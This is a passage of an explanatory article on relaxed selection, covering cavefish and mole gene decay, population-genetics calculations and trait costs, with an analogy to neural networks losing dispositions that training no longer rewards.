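# Relaxed selection: how unused traits are lost in evolution, and whether neural network training loses unrewarded dispositions the same way

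## What is relaxed selection, and what would its counterpart in training be?

Relaxed selection is the weakening or removal of a source of natural selection that used to maintain a trait. Biologists use the term when an organism's surroundings change so that something it once needed matters less, or not at all. The usual example is the Mexican tetra (*Astyanax mexicanus*), a small freshwater fish with two forms. The river form has large, working eyes, while adults of the form that lives in dark caves have no visible eyes. *Analysis of multi-trait evolution across independently evolved cavefish populations* (Choy, Enriquez and colleagues, 2026) reports 35 or more known cave populations, descended from river fish that colonised the caves at least twice. The two forms can still interbreed, and young cavefish start to grow eyes, which then shrink as the fish develop.

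Biologists still argue over whether those eyes were lost through chance or natural selection. A similar question arises for neural networks, because their training can also stop rewarding a behaviour it once produced.

### Some population genetics

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and cells use most genes to build proteins. Individuals can carry slightly different versions of a gene, called variants, and new variants arise by mutation, a change in the DNA such as a copying error. The fitness of a variant is the average number of surviving offspring its carriers leave, relative to everyone else. The selection coefficient, s, is the difference in fitness, written as a proportion. If fish with one variant leave 99 surviving young for every 100 that other fish leave, the variant has s = −0.01.

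A random change to a working part is more likely to damage it than to improve it (Johnson, Lahti and Blumstein, 2012, *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress*). Carriers of a harmful mutation leave fewer young, so the mutation dies out. This process, called purifying selection, preserves working parts but doesn't improve them. River fish, for example, depend on it in every generation to keep their eyesight good.

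Geneticists can look for traces of relaxed selection in DNA by comparing mutations that alter the protein a gene encodes with silent ones. Under purifying selection, protein-changing mutations accumulate more slowly, so the ratio of the two rates (dN/dS) falls below one; with no selection it sits near one. However, a gene's average ratio can hide relaxed selection at some of its sites. Suppose every site in a gene has a ratio of 0.1, and selection then lapses completely at a tenth of the sites. The average rises only to 0.19, which still looks like strong purifying selection. *Pervasive relaxed selection on spermatogenesis genes coincident with the evolution of polygyny* (2026), a study of gorillas, notes this problem and therefore uses a method that sorts sites into classes and tests whether selection has weakened on particular branches of the family tree.

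Chance also changes gene frequencies. Some fish happen to leave many young and others none, so a finite population passes on only a sample of its genes. This is genetic drift, and it is stronger in small populations. The relevant size is the effective population size, N, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. It is often far below the head count. *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* (2024) gives the example of a population of 1,000 that drifts like an ideal population of 100. The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the concept in 1931, according to *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), and worked out that drift removes a fraction 1/(2N) of a population's genetic variation per generation. For N = 100, that is half a percent. This fraction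 is also a rough threshold for selection. When s, whether positive or negative, is much smaller in size than 1/(2N), chance determines the variant's fate.

### One source of selection goes, the others stay

The definition at the head of this section comes from Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Relaxed selection in the wild*, a review of trait loss in natural populations. They focus on cases where a change in the environment weakens or removes a source of selection that used to matter. They acknowledge that selection can also weaken for other reasons. A population may become so small that genetic drift outweighs selection, or a gene may be duplicated, so that one copy can change while the other keeps the original function. Selection also weakens with age, since old animals have few offspring still to come.

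A trait is usually under several sources of selection at once, and relaxing one leaves the rest in force. Fish that moved into dark caves lost one reason to have eyes, but they also met other new conditions. *Water Parameters and Hydrodynamics in Rivers and Caves Hosting Astyanax mexicanus Populations* (2026) shows that cave water is very low in oxygen and much less conductive than river water.

Lahti and colleagues describe the possible results of relaxed selection with a fitness surface, a graph of fitness against the value of a trait. For eye size in a river fish, the graph is a hill that peaks at an intermediate size, because very small eyes are bad and very large ones are wasteful or fragile. Relaxing selection changes the hill in one of several ways.

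In the extreme case, selection on a trait vanishes altogether, and every value of the trait does equally well. In nature, they think, it is more likely that selection disappears in only one direction. On an island without predators, for example, a mutation that weakens an animal's escape behaviour does no harm, but one that makes it flee more readily would still waste energy.

Selection can also weaken without changing which trait is best. In polluted, murky water, female fish can't judge males' courtship displays as well, so a poor display hurts a male's chances of mating less than it would in clear water, even though the best display is the same.

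The best value of a trait can also change. Some plants make seeds without fertilising the egg cell but still need pollen to fertilise the endosperm, the seed's food store. Because their pollen no longer has to fertilise the egg, the best amount to produce is smaller.

These changes can combine, and the review gives the cavefish eye as a probable example. The best eye size is probably smaller in the cave than in the river, because eyes seem to trade off against other senses such as taste. Selection on eye size is probably weaker too, and once the eye is small enough, shrinking it further would make almost no difference to fitness. That would explain why embryos still begin to build an eye.

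The effects of relaxed selection are hard to predict because they depend on whatever selection remains, which is often unknown. By contrast, when a strong new source of selection appears, such as a predator, biologists can often predict how the prey will evolve. Females of the bushcricket *Poecilimon intermedius* reproduce without males and no longer need to hear a mate, yet they can still hear, perhaps because hearing helps them avoid bats. Flightless steamer-ducks have kept their wings and use them as oars. Lahti and colleagues expect a trait to decay quickly where it is costly and selection now favors a different value, slowly where variation in the trait barely affects fitness, and most slowly, or not at all, where selection on useful related traits maintains it. But they acknowledge that in 2009 nobody could test this ranking in the wild, because too few studies had measured the costs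 or established how long selection had been relaxed.

### Darwin, Romanes and Weismann on useless organs

Charles Darwin explained useless organs in two ways. The first was disuse, by which he thought an organ that an animal doesn't exercise shrinks during its life, and its young inherit some of the shrinkage. Biologists have since abandoned disuse as a general cause of evolution, but Darwin relied on it heavily for cave animals. He could not see how useless eyes would harm a creature living in the dark, so in editions of *On the Origin of Species* from 1859 to 1869 he wrote, "I attribute their loss wholly to disuse". The texts at Darwin Online show that he dropped "wholly" in 1872. His second explanation, which he applied to burrowing animals, was that reducing an organ could be an advantage. He had kept a tuco-tuco, a South American rodent, that was blind from an inflammation, and he reasoned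 that smaller eyes covered by fur might be an advantage underground.

His other explanation was economy, meaning that the body saves the material a useless part would take up. Up to 1869 he thought that this would tend to remove such parts entirely. In the 1872 text, also at Darwin Online, he limited economy to the early stages of a part's reduction, since a tiny remnant uses almost no material. Of the final disappearance he wrote, "Some additional explanation is here requisite which I cannot give." He guessed that if parts vary more often towards smaller sizes than larger ones, an unused organ would dwindle once selection stopped removing the smaller variations. With "mutate" in place of "vary", this is close to the modern account of neutral decay.

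Two years later the young physiologist George Romanes made a similar argument in a letter to Darwin of 10 July 1874. He proposed that "cessation of selection" was a cause of reduction in its own right, separate from disuse and from economy of growth. He argued that selection keeps the bat's wing at its present size by killing bats whose wings are too small. If selection stopped for long enough, more variations would fall below that size than above it, and the average would shrink as the bats interbred. He also thought that cave animals were poor evidence for disuse. The eye is rich in protein, so economy of growth ought to have acted on it, and he could not see how lack of exercise would shrink passive tissue such as the transparent front of the eye. Romanes asked only for suspended judgement on how much each cause contributed.

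August Weismann, the German zoologist who did most to discredit the inheritance of acquired characters, came to the same mechanism in the 1880s. His *Essays upon Heredity* uses the example of a bird of prey. Sharp sight persists in such birds because those with weak eyes starve. If the species had to live in total darkness, birds with poor eyes would breed as well as any others, and average eyesight would slowly decline. Weismann called this state panmixia, meaning general interbreeding. He thought an organ would disappear completely only if selection also acted against it, which would happen because a useless organ takes up "the place and the nutriment of other useful and important organs". Biologists later named this drain on energy the Weismann principle.

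Romanes thought Weismann had the order of events wrong. In an 1890 article reprinted in his *Darwin, and After Darwin*, he distinguished the cessation of selection from its reversal, meaning selection against the organ. A useless organ uses the most energy while it is large. Selection may well act against it when it makes up a hundredth of the body, but at a thousandth, shrinking it further saves too little energy to matter much. Energy savings should therefore drive the beginning of the loss, whereas Weismann had used them to explain the end. The two also disagreed widely on how much an organ could shrink through cessation alone. Romanes estimated 10 to 20 percent and read Weismann as claiming about 95. A third naturalist, Conwy Lloyd Morgan, considered 5 percent generous.

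None of these figures came from measuring the process, and Romanes's depended on a "force of heredity" that fades when selection stops maintaining it. Genetics has found no such force. His distinction between the cessation and the reversal of selection has lasted much better, and which of the two occurred is still the first thing to establish about any lost trait.

Researchers then paid little attention to the subject for much of the twentieth century. Lahti and colleagues attribute this partly to the habit of seeing evolution as progress, which made loss look like a side issue. The older name for it, "regressive evolution", reinforced that view. Johnson and colleagues advise against the term because a cavefish without eyes has not returned to an earlier state. Its ancestors had eyes for as long as they had been fish.

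### How training changes a network

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, with simple non-linear steps between them. In a language model, the input is text converted to numbers, and the output is a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The numbers the network multiplies by are called its weights. A large model has billions of them, and they store everything it learned in training.

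Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number for how badly the network did on some examples. A language model that learns from text has a high loss when it gave the actual next word a low probability. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step down its slope:

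new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose. With η = 0.01, a slope of 2 lowers the weight by 0.02, and a slope of zero leaves it unchanged. Training repeats this step many thousands of times on new examples.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of fixed examples. The model produces an answer, and a person, a program or another model gives it a reward. The weights then change so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Fine-tuning is further training, by either method, of an already trained model. Developers typically train a model on a very large body of general text first, then fine-tune it to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or write working code.

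A disposition is a model's trained tendency to behave in a certain way in certain situations, such as answering a French question in French. The word implies nothing about wishes or intentions. A model can have a disposition for a situation that it has not met for a long time.

### Unrewarded is not the same as penalised

Suppose developers train a model to answer in the language of the question, then fine-tune it only on programming tasks in English. The new data contains no French questions, so training neither reinforces nor penalises the habit of answering them in French. The habit is now an unrewarded disposition, which corresponds to the eyes of a fish that has just entered a cave. If the new data included French questions with English answers, training would act directly against the habit, which Romanes would have called a reversal of selection.

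The line is easy to misplace, because "no reward" can amount to a penalty. Consider reinforcement learning in its simplest form, in which the model has one adjustable score for each possible reply to a question, and a higher score makes that reply more probable. On average, one step of training changes a reply's score in proportion to

p × (R − R̄)

where p is the probability of the reply, R its reward, and R̄ the average reward over all the replies that the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. Let the model answer a French programming question in French half the time and in English half the time. If the grader checks only whether the code runs, and it runs in both cases, both replies earn 1, the average is 1, and neither score moves. Now let the grader give 1 to English replies and 0 to French ones. The average is 0.5, so the French reply changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25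 and the English reply by +0.25. Nobody subtracted a point for French, and training still drives it out. Fitness is relative in the same way. Eyed fish lose ground whenever eyeless fish leave more young, whether or not eyes do any harm in themselves.

Training on example text works against alternatives more directly. Each step raises the probability of the word that actually came next and lowers the combined probability of all the others, so a habit that conflicts with the examples weakens whenever they include a situation where it would appear. A penalty can also be indirect. A reward for short answers isn't aimed at courtesy, but it will tend to make a model drop polite phrases because they take up words. This is another case of a shifted optimum, and for a neural network it counts as a penalty.

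The remaining dispositions are unrewarded in the strict sense, and it is unclear what would remove them. The genes for a cavefish's eyes keep mutating whether or not the fish can use its eyes, but weights do not mutate, and plain gradient descent does not change them where the slope is zero. At least two things might remove a disposition that training has stopped rewarding. One is weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Another is interference, the damage to an old behaviour when training on something else changes weights that both use.

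## How does a useless trait decay when nothing selects against it?

Genes mutate at the same rate whether or not an animal needs them. In a river, purifying selection removes most of the damage to a fish's eye genes. In a dark cave the damage does no harm, so selection doesn't remove it, and chance occasionally spreads a damaged version through the whole population. Geneticists call this neutral decay because the selection coefficient, s, is zero.

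The easiest damage to trace is the loss-of-function mutation, which stops a gene from working. A cell reads a gene's protein-coding sequence three DNA letters, or bases, at a time. Some of these mutations put a stop signal in the middle of the sequence. Others insert or delete a base or two, which shifts the reading frame so that the cell misreads everything after that point. Still others destroy the signals that mark where to begin, where to end, or which stretches to cut out. One such mutation is usually enough to disable the gene, which biologists then call a pseudogene.

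### Why population size cancels out

Fish are diploid, meaning each carries two copies of nearly every gene. A population of N fish therefore has 2N copies of a given gene. If μ is the chance that a copy picks up a new loss-of-function mutation in one generation, the population gains 2Nμ such mutations per generation on average.

Most of these soon disappear. Geneticists work out their fate with the Wright-Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and the British statistician Ronald Fisher. In the model, the 2N copies of the next generation are random draws from the copies of the present one, and the same copy can come up several times or not at all. Suppose a fraction p of the copies carries a neutral mutation. After one round of draws the fraction is still p on average, but it varies around that average with a variance of

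p(1 − p) / (2N)

The typical change in one generation is the square root of the variance. With p = 0.5, it is about 3.5 percentage points for N = 100 and about a third of a point for N = 10,000. The same formula gives Wright's figure for the variation that drift removes, a fraction 1/(2N) per generation, because the average value of p(1 − p) falls by exactly this variance each generation. The variance is zero at p = 0, when the mutation has vanished, and at p = 1, when it has reached every copy of the gene. Geneticists then say it has fixed.

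Drift must eventually take a neutral mutation to one of those two ends. Since the average fraction never changes along the way, the chance of ending at 1 has to equal the fraction at the start. A new mutation starts as a single copy among 2N, so it fixes with probability 1/(2N). The rate at which losses fix is then

2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

If μ is one in a million, a population of 100 fish gains a new loss-of-function mutation in the gene about once every 5,000 generations, and each mutation has a 1 in 200 chance of fixing. In a population of 10,000, a new mutation arises about every 50 generations and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of fixing. Both populations therefore fix an average of one mutation per million generations.

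Decay lags behind the formula in a very large population, because a mutation that fixes takes about 4N generations to do so. Policarpo, Fumey and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates*, therefore apply the formula only where N is much smaller than 1/μ, which is about 1.3 million generations for the fish they studied. In their simulations of populations with effective sizes from 100 to 1,000, size made almost no difference.

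If mutations that disable a useless gene become fixed at rate μ per generation, the chance that the gene still works after t generations is e^(−μt), the same curve as for radioactive decay. The gene's half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of still working, is ln 2/μ.

### Nineteen broken genes in a Cuban cavefish

Policarpo and colleagues sequenced the genomes of two related cave-dwelling fish from Cuba. *Lucifuga dentata* is blind and has no pigment, while *Lucifuga gibarensis* has small, working eyes. The researchers searched each genome for 76 genes that fish use to detect light, most of them active only in the eye. In *L. dentata*, 19 of these genes carried at least one loss-of-function mutation, compared with five in *L. gibarensis* and one in total across three surface-dwelling relatives.

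To turn that count into a time, they needed μ. They assumed that each base mutates with probability 10⁻⁸ per generation, a figure measured in humans. Loss-of-function mutations of the kinds they could recognise should arise at about 0.072 times the rate for a single base, per base of gene, and the average vision gene is 1,091 bases long. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.78 × 10⁻⁶ losses per gene per generation. With 57 of the 76 genes still intact,

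t = −ln(1 − 19/76) / (0.78 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 370,000 generations

Their own estimate is 367,779 generations, but it is imprecise, because any value from about 274,000 to 481,000 would give exactly 19 losses with a probability above 5 percent.

At this rate, a single gene has a half-life of about 890,000 generations. A trait that needs many working genes fails much sooner. A set of 76 useless genes should lose one about every 17,000 generations, and sometimes one loss is enough to end a function. Springer, Emerling and Gatesy note in *Three Blind Moles* (2023) that a single mutation in either the *CNGA3* or *CNGB3* gene can abolish a mammal's vision in bright light.

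The calculation assumes that all 76 genes had become useless. The way the mutations are scattered offers a check on that. Policarpo and colleagues found 22 mutations in the 19 disabled genes. If only those 19 genes were free to decay, the mutations would have piled up on them, and several genes would have three or more. If all 76 were free, most hits would be single. Their formula gives these expected numbers of genes:

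| Mutations in the gene | Observed | Expected if all 76 are useless | Expected if only 19 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 56.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 | 16 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

For the blind species, the model fit well with any number of useless genes from about 60 upwards. For *L. gibarensis*, which can still see, the best fit was about 15. So selection seems to have stopped maintaining nearly all of the visual system in the blind species, but only a small part of it in *L. gibarensis*.

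### Reading relaxed selection from the ratio ω

The dN/dS ratio (ω) provides separate evidence. Once selection on a gene ends, ω for new mutations is 1. Older mutations on the same branch accumulated under purifying selection, so they keep the branch's average below 1. The longer the gene has been useless, the closer the average is to 1.

That makes ω usable as a clock. Policarpo and colleagues estimated that the two *Lucifuga* species split 4.1 million years ago. On the branch leading to the sighted species, ω for the vision genes was 0.27, and on the blind one it was 0.50. Let x be the share of the blind branch's history during which selection was absent:

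0.27 × (1 − x) + 1 × x = 0.50

This gives x = 0.32, or 1.3 million years. A second method, also based on the shift in ω, gave 1.5 million years. A third estimate came from a machine-learning program that scores how harmful each protein change is likely to be. About two thirds of the changes in *L. dentata* looked like unselected mutations and one third like changes that had survived purifying selection, which corresponds to 1.4 million years.

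At four years per generation, 370,000 generations is about 1.5 million years, so the count of broken genes agrees with these dates. But nobody knows the generation time of *L. dentata*. Policarpo and colleagues chose four years as realistic for a fish that may breed for about ten, and at two years the same count would give about 740,000 years. The agreement shows that the methods are compatible but doesn't confirm the dates. The three ω dates are also not fully independent of one another, since all of them assume that *Lucifuga* split from a surface relative 80 million years ago.

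Wertheim, Murrell and colleagues (2015), in *RELAX*, devised the test that the gorilla study used to find relaxed selection hidden by a gene's average. It gives each of three classes of sites its own ω and compares a chosen set of branches with a reference set. In the chosen branches, each ω becomes the reference value raised to a power k:

ω(test) = ω(reference)^k

If k is 1, selection is equally strong in both sets. A k below 1 moves every ω towards 1. At k = 0.2, a tightly constrained class with ω = 0.1 moves to 0.63, and a class with ω = 5, where selection favours change, drops to 1.4. A k above 1 means selection has intensified. Policarpo and colleagues found k = 0.2, a strong relaxation, for the vision genes of *L. dentata*, and k = 0.5 for those of the Mexican tetra.

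A low k can also result from a fall in effective population size, as Wertheim and colleagues point out, and cave populations are often small. But a small population would weaken selection on all genes alike. In *L. dentata*, the genes for the circadian clock, the body's internal daily rhythm, showed no shift, and none of the 36 that Policarpo and colleagues examined was broken. This points to darkness as the main cause of the weakened selection. The pigmentation genes are harder to interpret because their k was 0.48, yet only 8 of 237 were broken, about the same proportion as in a surface relative.

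### Moles and older cavefish

If decay continues for long enough, most of the useless genes will be broken and each will carry many mutations. Some vision genes in mammals that live underground have reached this stage. Policarpo and colleagues compared their cavefish with published counts for three burrowing species. Two vision genes of the Cape golden mole carry 28 loss-of-function mutations each, and one gene of the star-nosed mole carries 54. No cavefish gene in the comparison had more than five. An average *Lucifuga* vision gene would gain one such mutation every 1.3 million generations, so dozens in one gene imply tens of millions of generations, allowing for differences in gene length. This is consistent with the estimate that these mammals' ancestors moved underground about 25 million years ago.

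The star-nosed mole also has the fewest broken vision genes of the three, with seven. It often leaves its burrow and still uses light, so selection maintains most of its visual system, but a few of the genes have been useless for a very long time. The number of broken genes depends on both time and how much of a system has become useless, whereas the number of mutations within one gene depends mainly on how long that gene has been useless.

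Springer and colleagues examined 38 eye genes in two species of golden mole and in the southern marsupial mole of Australia, whose eyes are all buried under skin. They estimated that golden moles' genes for the lens and cornea have evolved without selection for about 26 million years. In the Cape golden mole, all 13 of these genes are broken, with 79 disabling mutations between them. They estimated 17.8 million years for the marsupial mole, whose genes have decayed less.

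The marsupial mole's eyes, however, have decayed more. They have no lens and no light-detecting cells, while golden moles' eyes retain a recognisable lens and both types of cell. Springer and colleagues suggest that natural selection sped up the loss in the marsupial mole, perhaps because sand injures eyes. Even so, they expect most of its broken genes to have decayed neutrally. Selection may favour the mutation that first ruins a lens, but later mutations in other lens genes have no effect because the lens is already gone. Gene decay can therefore show how long a structure has been useless, but not what caused its loss.

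Cavefish with a longer history than *Lucifuga* live in eastern North America. Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes*, examined 88 light-related genes in this family and its surface relatives. At most 3 percent were broken in the surface species, compared with 10 to 48 percent in the blind cave species. The four groups of cave species had mostly lost different genes, or had lost the same gene through different mutations. Even two groups that are each other's closest relatives inherited only one loss-of-function mutation from their common ancestor. Brownstein and colleagues conclude that the family colonised caves at least four times.

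Their version of the calculation puts the start of decay between 114,000 and 768,000 generations ago, depending on the lineage. Decay began earliest in the Ozark cavefish, *Troglichthys rosae*, about 750,000 generations ago. Its generation time is between 3 and 15 years, which puts the start at 2.25 to 11.3 million years ago. Dating the decay from the family tree alone would have put it too early, because this lineage separated from the others at least eight million years before its vision genes began to decay.

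In 2020, Policarpo and colleagues suspected that blind fish cannot survive in caves for more than a few million years, because cavefish genes carried so few mutations. They said a blind cavefish with most of its vision genes broken, and many mutations in each, would refute the idea. The Ozark cavefish does not meet that test, with 44 mutations in 25 broken genes, but the upper end of its date range would seriously challenge the proposal.

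### What the dates assume

All of these estimates assume a constant, known mutation rate, but the rate is neither precisely constant nor precisely known. Published rates for cichlids, another group of fish, run from 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ per base per generation. Using those values in the *Lucifuga* calculation gives dates from about a million generations ago to 56,000. Brownstein and colleagues had better grounds for choosing 10⁻⁸, since measured rates in fish more closely related to theirs fall between 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁸. Halving their rate would double all their age estimates.

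Converting the single-base mutation rate into a rate of gene loss adds more uncertainty. The two studies used similar methods, but the amblyopsid study estimated 0.103 loss-of-function mutations per single-base mutation, while the *Lucifuga* study estimated 0.072. Most of the difference comes from the rate of frameshift insertions and deletions, which each study estimated from the few dozen mutations it had found.

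The calculation also assumes that selection ended all at once, but eyes probably became useless in stages. In golden moles, Springer and colleagues estimated that selection ended 26 million years ago on the lens and cornea genes and 16 million years ago on the genes that start the response to bright light. If some genes in a set are still useful, the true date is older than the calculated one. When Policarpo and colleagues assumed that only 50 of the *L. dentata* genes were free to decay, their estimate rose from 368,000 generations to 611,000. The calculated date can also be too old if losing a gene was an advantage, because its mutations then fixed at a rate higher than μ.

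Geology provides a rough independent check. Sediments in Mammoth Cave in Kentucky are about 3.25 million years old, and some in caves of the Cumberland Plateau are about 5.7 million. Brownstein and colleagues' minimum age for the region's cave systems, 1.5 to 6.8 million years assuming mid-range generation times, covers both. That range is so wide, though, that the check could only detect a badly wrong clock.

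A high count of broken genes does not prove relaxed selection on any particular trait. In *Gene losses may contribute to subterranean adaptations*, Zheng, Hua and colleagues (2022) found 167 recently lost genes in the naked mole-rat and 139 in the blind mole-rat. They found 341 in the guinea pig, which lives above ground, although they did not screen its genome for sequencing errors as they did the mole-rats'. The mole-rats differ from the guinea pig in the type of gene they lost, with vision genes over-represented in both. Spare gene copies can also inflate a count. The ancestors of the Chinese cavefish genus *Sinocyclocheilus* duplicated their whole genome, and Policarpo and colleagues found that even a surface species with large eyes has 10 percent of its vision genes broken. That species has lost both copies of a gene in only one case, compared with seven in a blind species.

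### Genes with a second job

Darkness relaxes selection only on traits that need light to be useful. Many genes affect several traits (pleiotropy), and a mutation that disables such a gene is still harmful in a cave, so purifying selection continues to remove it.

Springer and colleagues included six such genes as controls in their study of moles. Among them, *CRYAB* makes a lens protein that also occurs in muscle, *CNGB1* is also involved in smell, and mice without *GNB3* have slow heartbeats. All six were intact in both golden moles and in the marsupial mole, while dozens of genes that serve only the eye were broken.

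Pigment genes show the same split between genes with one main function and genes with several. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish*, compared a pale, eyeless Chinese cavefish, *Triplophysa rosa*, with a pigmented surface relative. Seventeen genes that do little besides make pigment had an average ω of 0.547 in the cavefish and 0.251 in the surface fish. The 58 pigment genes with other functions averaged 0.246 and 0.186, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across the whole genome, ω was only slightly higher in the cavefish (0.292 against 0.259), so a small population cannot explain most of the rise in the seventeen genes.

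Researchers do not always know in advance which genes have a second job. In golden moles, the genes that start the response to dim light are all intact, even though no optic nerve connects the eyes to the brain. Springer and colleagues also sequenced two marsupial moles and found the same genes intact in one and only one of them broken in the other. They propose that most of these genes work elsewhere in the body, possibly in sperm, which use the eye's dim-light pigment to sense temperature. They thought it less likely that the nerve disappeared too recently for the genes to decay, because several golden mole species lack the connection and probably inherited its absence from a common ancestor. The sperm explanation remains a conjecture for most of the genes. Because their survival is the main reason to suspect a second job, testing for one would require experiments that disable each gene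 and look for harm outside the eye.

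## How does selection remove a trait that costs more than it gives?

At the neutral rate, a useless cavefish vision gene still has an even chance of working after about 890,000 generations. Some useless traits disappear much sooner. After a clean-up removed cadmium from a site where *Limnodrilus* worms lived, their resistance to the metal fell steeply within 9 to 18 generations, which is too fast for new mutations to spread by drift. According to Lahti and colleagues, worms without resistance probably moved in from neighbouring areas, and selection may also have acted against resistance.

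Selection removes a useless trait if having it lowers fitness. How fast this happens depends on how much the trait lowers fitness, how large the population is and how often mutations disable the trait.

### Where the cost comes from

A constitutive cost is one that a trait imposes in every environment, even where the trait is useful and its benefit outweighs the cost. The most general constitutive cost is energy. For example, white campion plants that have escaped their usual herbivores and parasites have weaker defences than their ancestors but grow and reproduce more, which suggests that the defences used up resources.

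Other constitutive costs come from a compromise in how the trait works. Some *Culex* mosquitoes resist insecticide because they make an altered version of acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that the nervous system needs. The insecticide no longer disables the enzyme, but the enzyme also does its normal job less well. Resistant mosquitoes are smaller as adults, survive the winter less often and fall to predators more often. Where nobody sprays insecticide, resistance has no benefit to offset these disadvantages.

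A trait's constitutive costs can shrink over time. In a New England population of the potato beetle, one of several costs of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genetic changes compensated for it. Lahti and colleagues therefore expect older traits to have lower costs than new ones, at least for a time. If they are right, selection should remove a long-established trait more slowly than a recent one.

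A contingent cost arises only in certain environments. The threespine stickleback, a small fish, has rows of bony plates along its sides that protect it from larger fish. Many populations have moved from the ocean into lakes, where fewer predatory fish hunt them, and have lost much of this armour. The plates are useful less often in a lake, and sticklebacks that are developing them grow more slowly in fresh water but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water contains fewer of the ions needed to build bone. Measuring armoured fish in the sea would therefore not have revealed this cost. Legs also became a hindrance to the ancestors of whales only once those animals spent much of their time swimming.

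The distinction isn't always clear. A structure may use the same number of calories everywhere, but losing those calories does more harm where food is scarce.

A trait can also disappear as a side effect of selection on another trait. In antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation improves one trait and damages another, and it spreads because of the improvement. When laboratory conditions favour fruit flies that lay their eggs early, the flies become less able to survive starvation and drying out. They need neither ability in the laboratory, so nothing opposes the decline. Lahti and colleagues count such trade-offs as another type of cost. But if a trait is costly in itself, any mutation that disables it removes that cost. Under pleiotropy, selection favours a disabling mutation only if it also improves something else, so a population in which no such mutation arises may keep the useless trait.

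In 2009 Lahti and colleagues concluded that most studies that tested whether selection played a role in trait loss had found that it did. This may overstate how often selection contributes to trait loss in nature, because researchers are more likely to look for selection where they already suspect a cost.

### How much a cost speeds up the loss

Suppose a mutation disables a gene for a useless trait in a population of N fish. Fish with one broken copy leave a fraction s more young than fish with none, and fish with two leave 2s more. The mutation is beneficial, but it starts as a single copy and can still be lost by chance.

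The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out its chances in the 1920s. Suppose each copy of the mutation leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, with an average of 1 + s. Let P be the probability that its descendants never die out. They do die out if the line of every copy in the next generation does, and for random numbers of this kind (a Poisson distribution) that gives

1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

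When s and P are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)P + P²/2. Cancelling terms leaves sP = P²/2, so

P ≈ 2s

A beneficial mutation with s = 0.005 has a 1 percent chance of becoming fixed and a 99 percent chance of being lost to drift.

The population gains 2Nμ loss-of-function mutations in the gene per generation, so the rate at which losses fix is

2Nμ × 2s = 4Nsμ

Selection against the trait makes losses fix 4Ns times faster than the neutral rate, μ. Policarpo and colleagues calculated a mutation rate of μ = 0.78 × 10⁻⁶ for *Lucifuga* vision genes. With that rate, N = 1,000 and s = 0.005, 4Ns is 20, and the expected wait falls from about 1.3 million generations to about 64,000. The mutation then takes a few thousand generations at most to spread through a population this small.

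Unlike the neutral rate, the rate under selection depends on population size. A larger population produces more mutations, and each has the same 2s chance of fixing. With N = 10,000, the expected wait falls to 6,400 generations.

The approximation fails when s is very small. A more general formula, due to the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura, gives the speed-up over neutral decay as

4Ns / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

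For N = 1,000 and the same mutation rate, the results are:

| Advantage of the loss (s) | 4Ns | Speed-up | Expected wait in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,280,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.04 | 1.02 | 1,260,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1,060,000 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 4.1 | 315,000 |
| 0.005 | 20 | 20 | 64,000 |
| 0.02 | 80 | 80 | 16,000 |

A trait's fitness disadvantage, s, has little effect on how quickly the trait is lost when s is well below 1/(4N), which is 0.00025 in this population. A disadvantage of one part in 10,000 shortens the wait for loss by less than a fifth. Nobody could detect that in real genomes, since estimates of the mutation rate differ by much more. In a population of a million, the same disadvantage would speed up losses 400 times.

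The formula also applies to useful genes, for which s is negative. With s = −0.005, purifying selection reduces the rate at which broken copies fix to about one 24-millionth of the neutral rate.

These figures apply when a single broken copy already brings half the saving. Often one working copy is enough to build the trait at full size, so only fish with two broken copies save anything. If those fish gain the same 1 percent as before, the chance that a loss fixes is √(2 × 0.01/(πN)), or about 0.25 percent. Losses then fix only about five times as fast as neutral ones, and the wait is about 250,000 generations.

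Traits that depend on many genes are lost faster. Suppose that breaking any one of 76 genes would eliminate a trait and the whole fitness disadvantage it causes. The first loss would then be expected after about 840 generations, and the mutation would take longer than that to spread. After that, the other 75 genes decay at about the neutral rate, as Springer and colleagues proposed for the marsupial mole.

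In a very large population, disabling mutations arise all the time, and waiting for one is no longer the slow step. Masel, King and Maughan (2007), in *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, calculated how long an unused ability lasts in an unchanging environment. The answer is roughly proportional to

1 / (m + s/2)

where m is the rate of mutations that disable the ability and s is the advantage of losing it. Population size enters only through its logarithm. With m at one in a million and no cost, this term is a million generations. A cost of one in 10,000 cuts it to about 20,000. In this setting, a cost is negligible when it is well below the mutation rate.

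### Twelve flasks of *E. coli*

Testing these ideas requires many generations and a record of the changes. In 1988 the American microbiologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical cells. Each lives in 10 millilitres of liquid, with glucose as the only food the ancestor could use. Every day, researchers transfer one hundredth of each culture to fresh liquid, where the bacteria double about 6.6 times before the next transfer. They also freeze samples, which they can revive to compare ancestors with descendants.

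The ancestor could grow on many other foods. The populations have not needed those abilities since 1988, so selection on them is relaxed. The question is how quickly those abilities decay and why.

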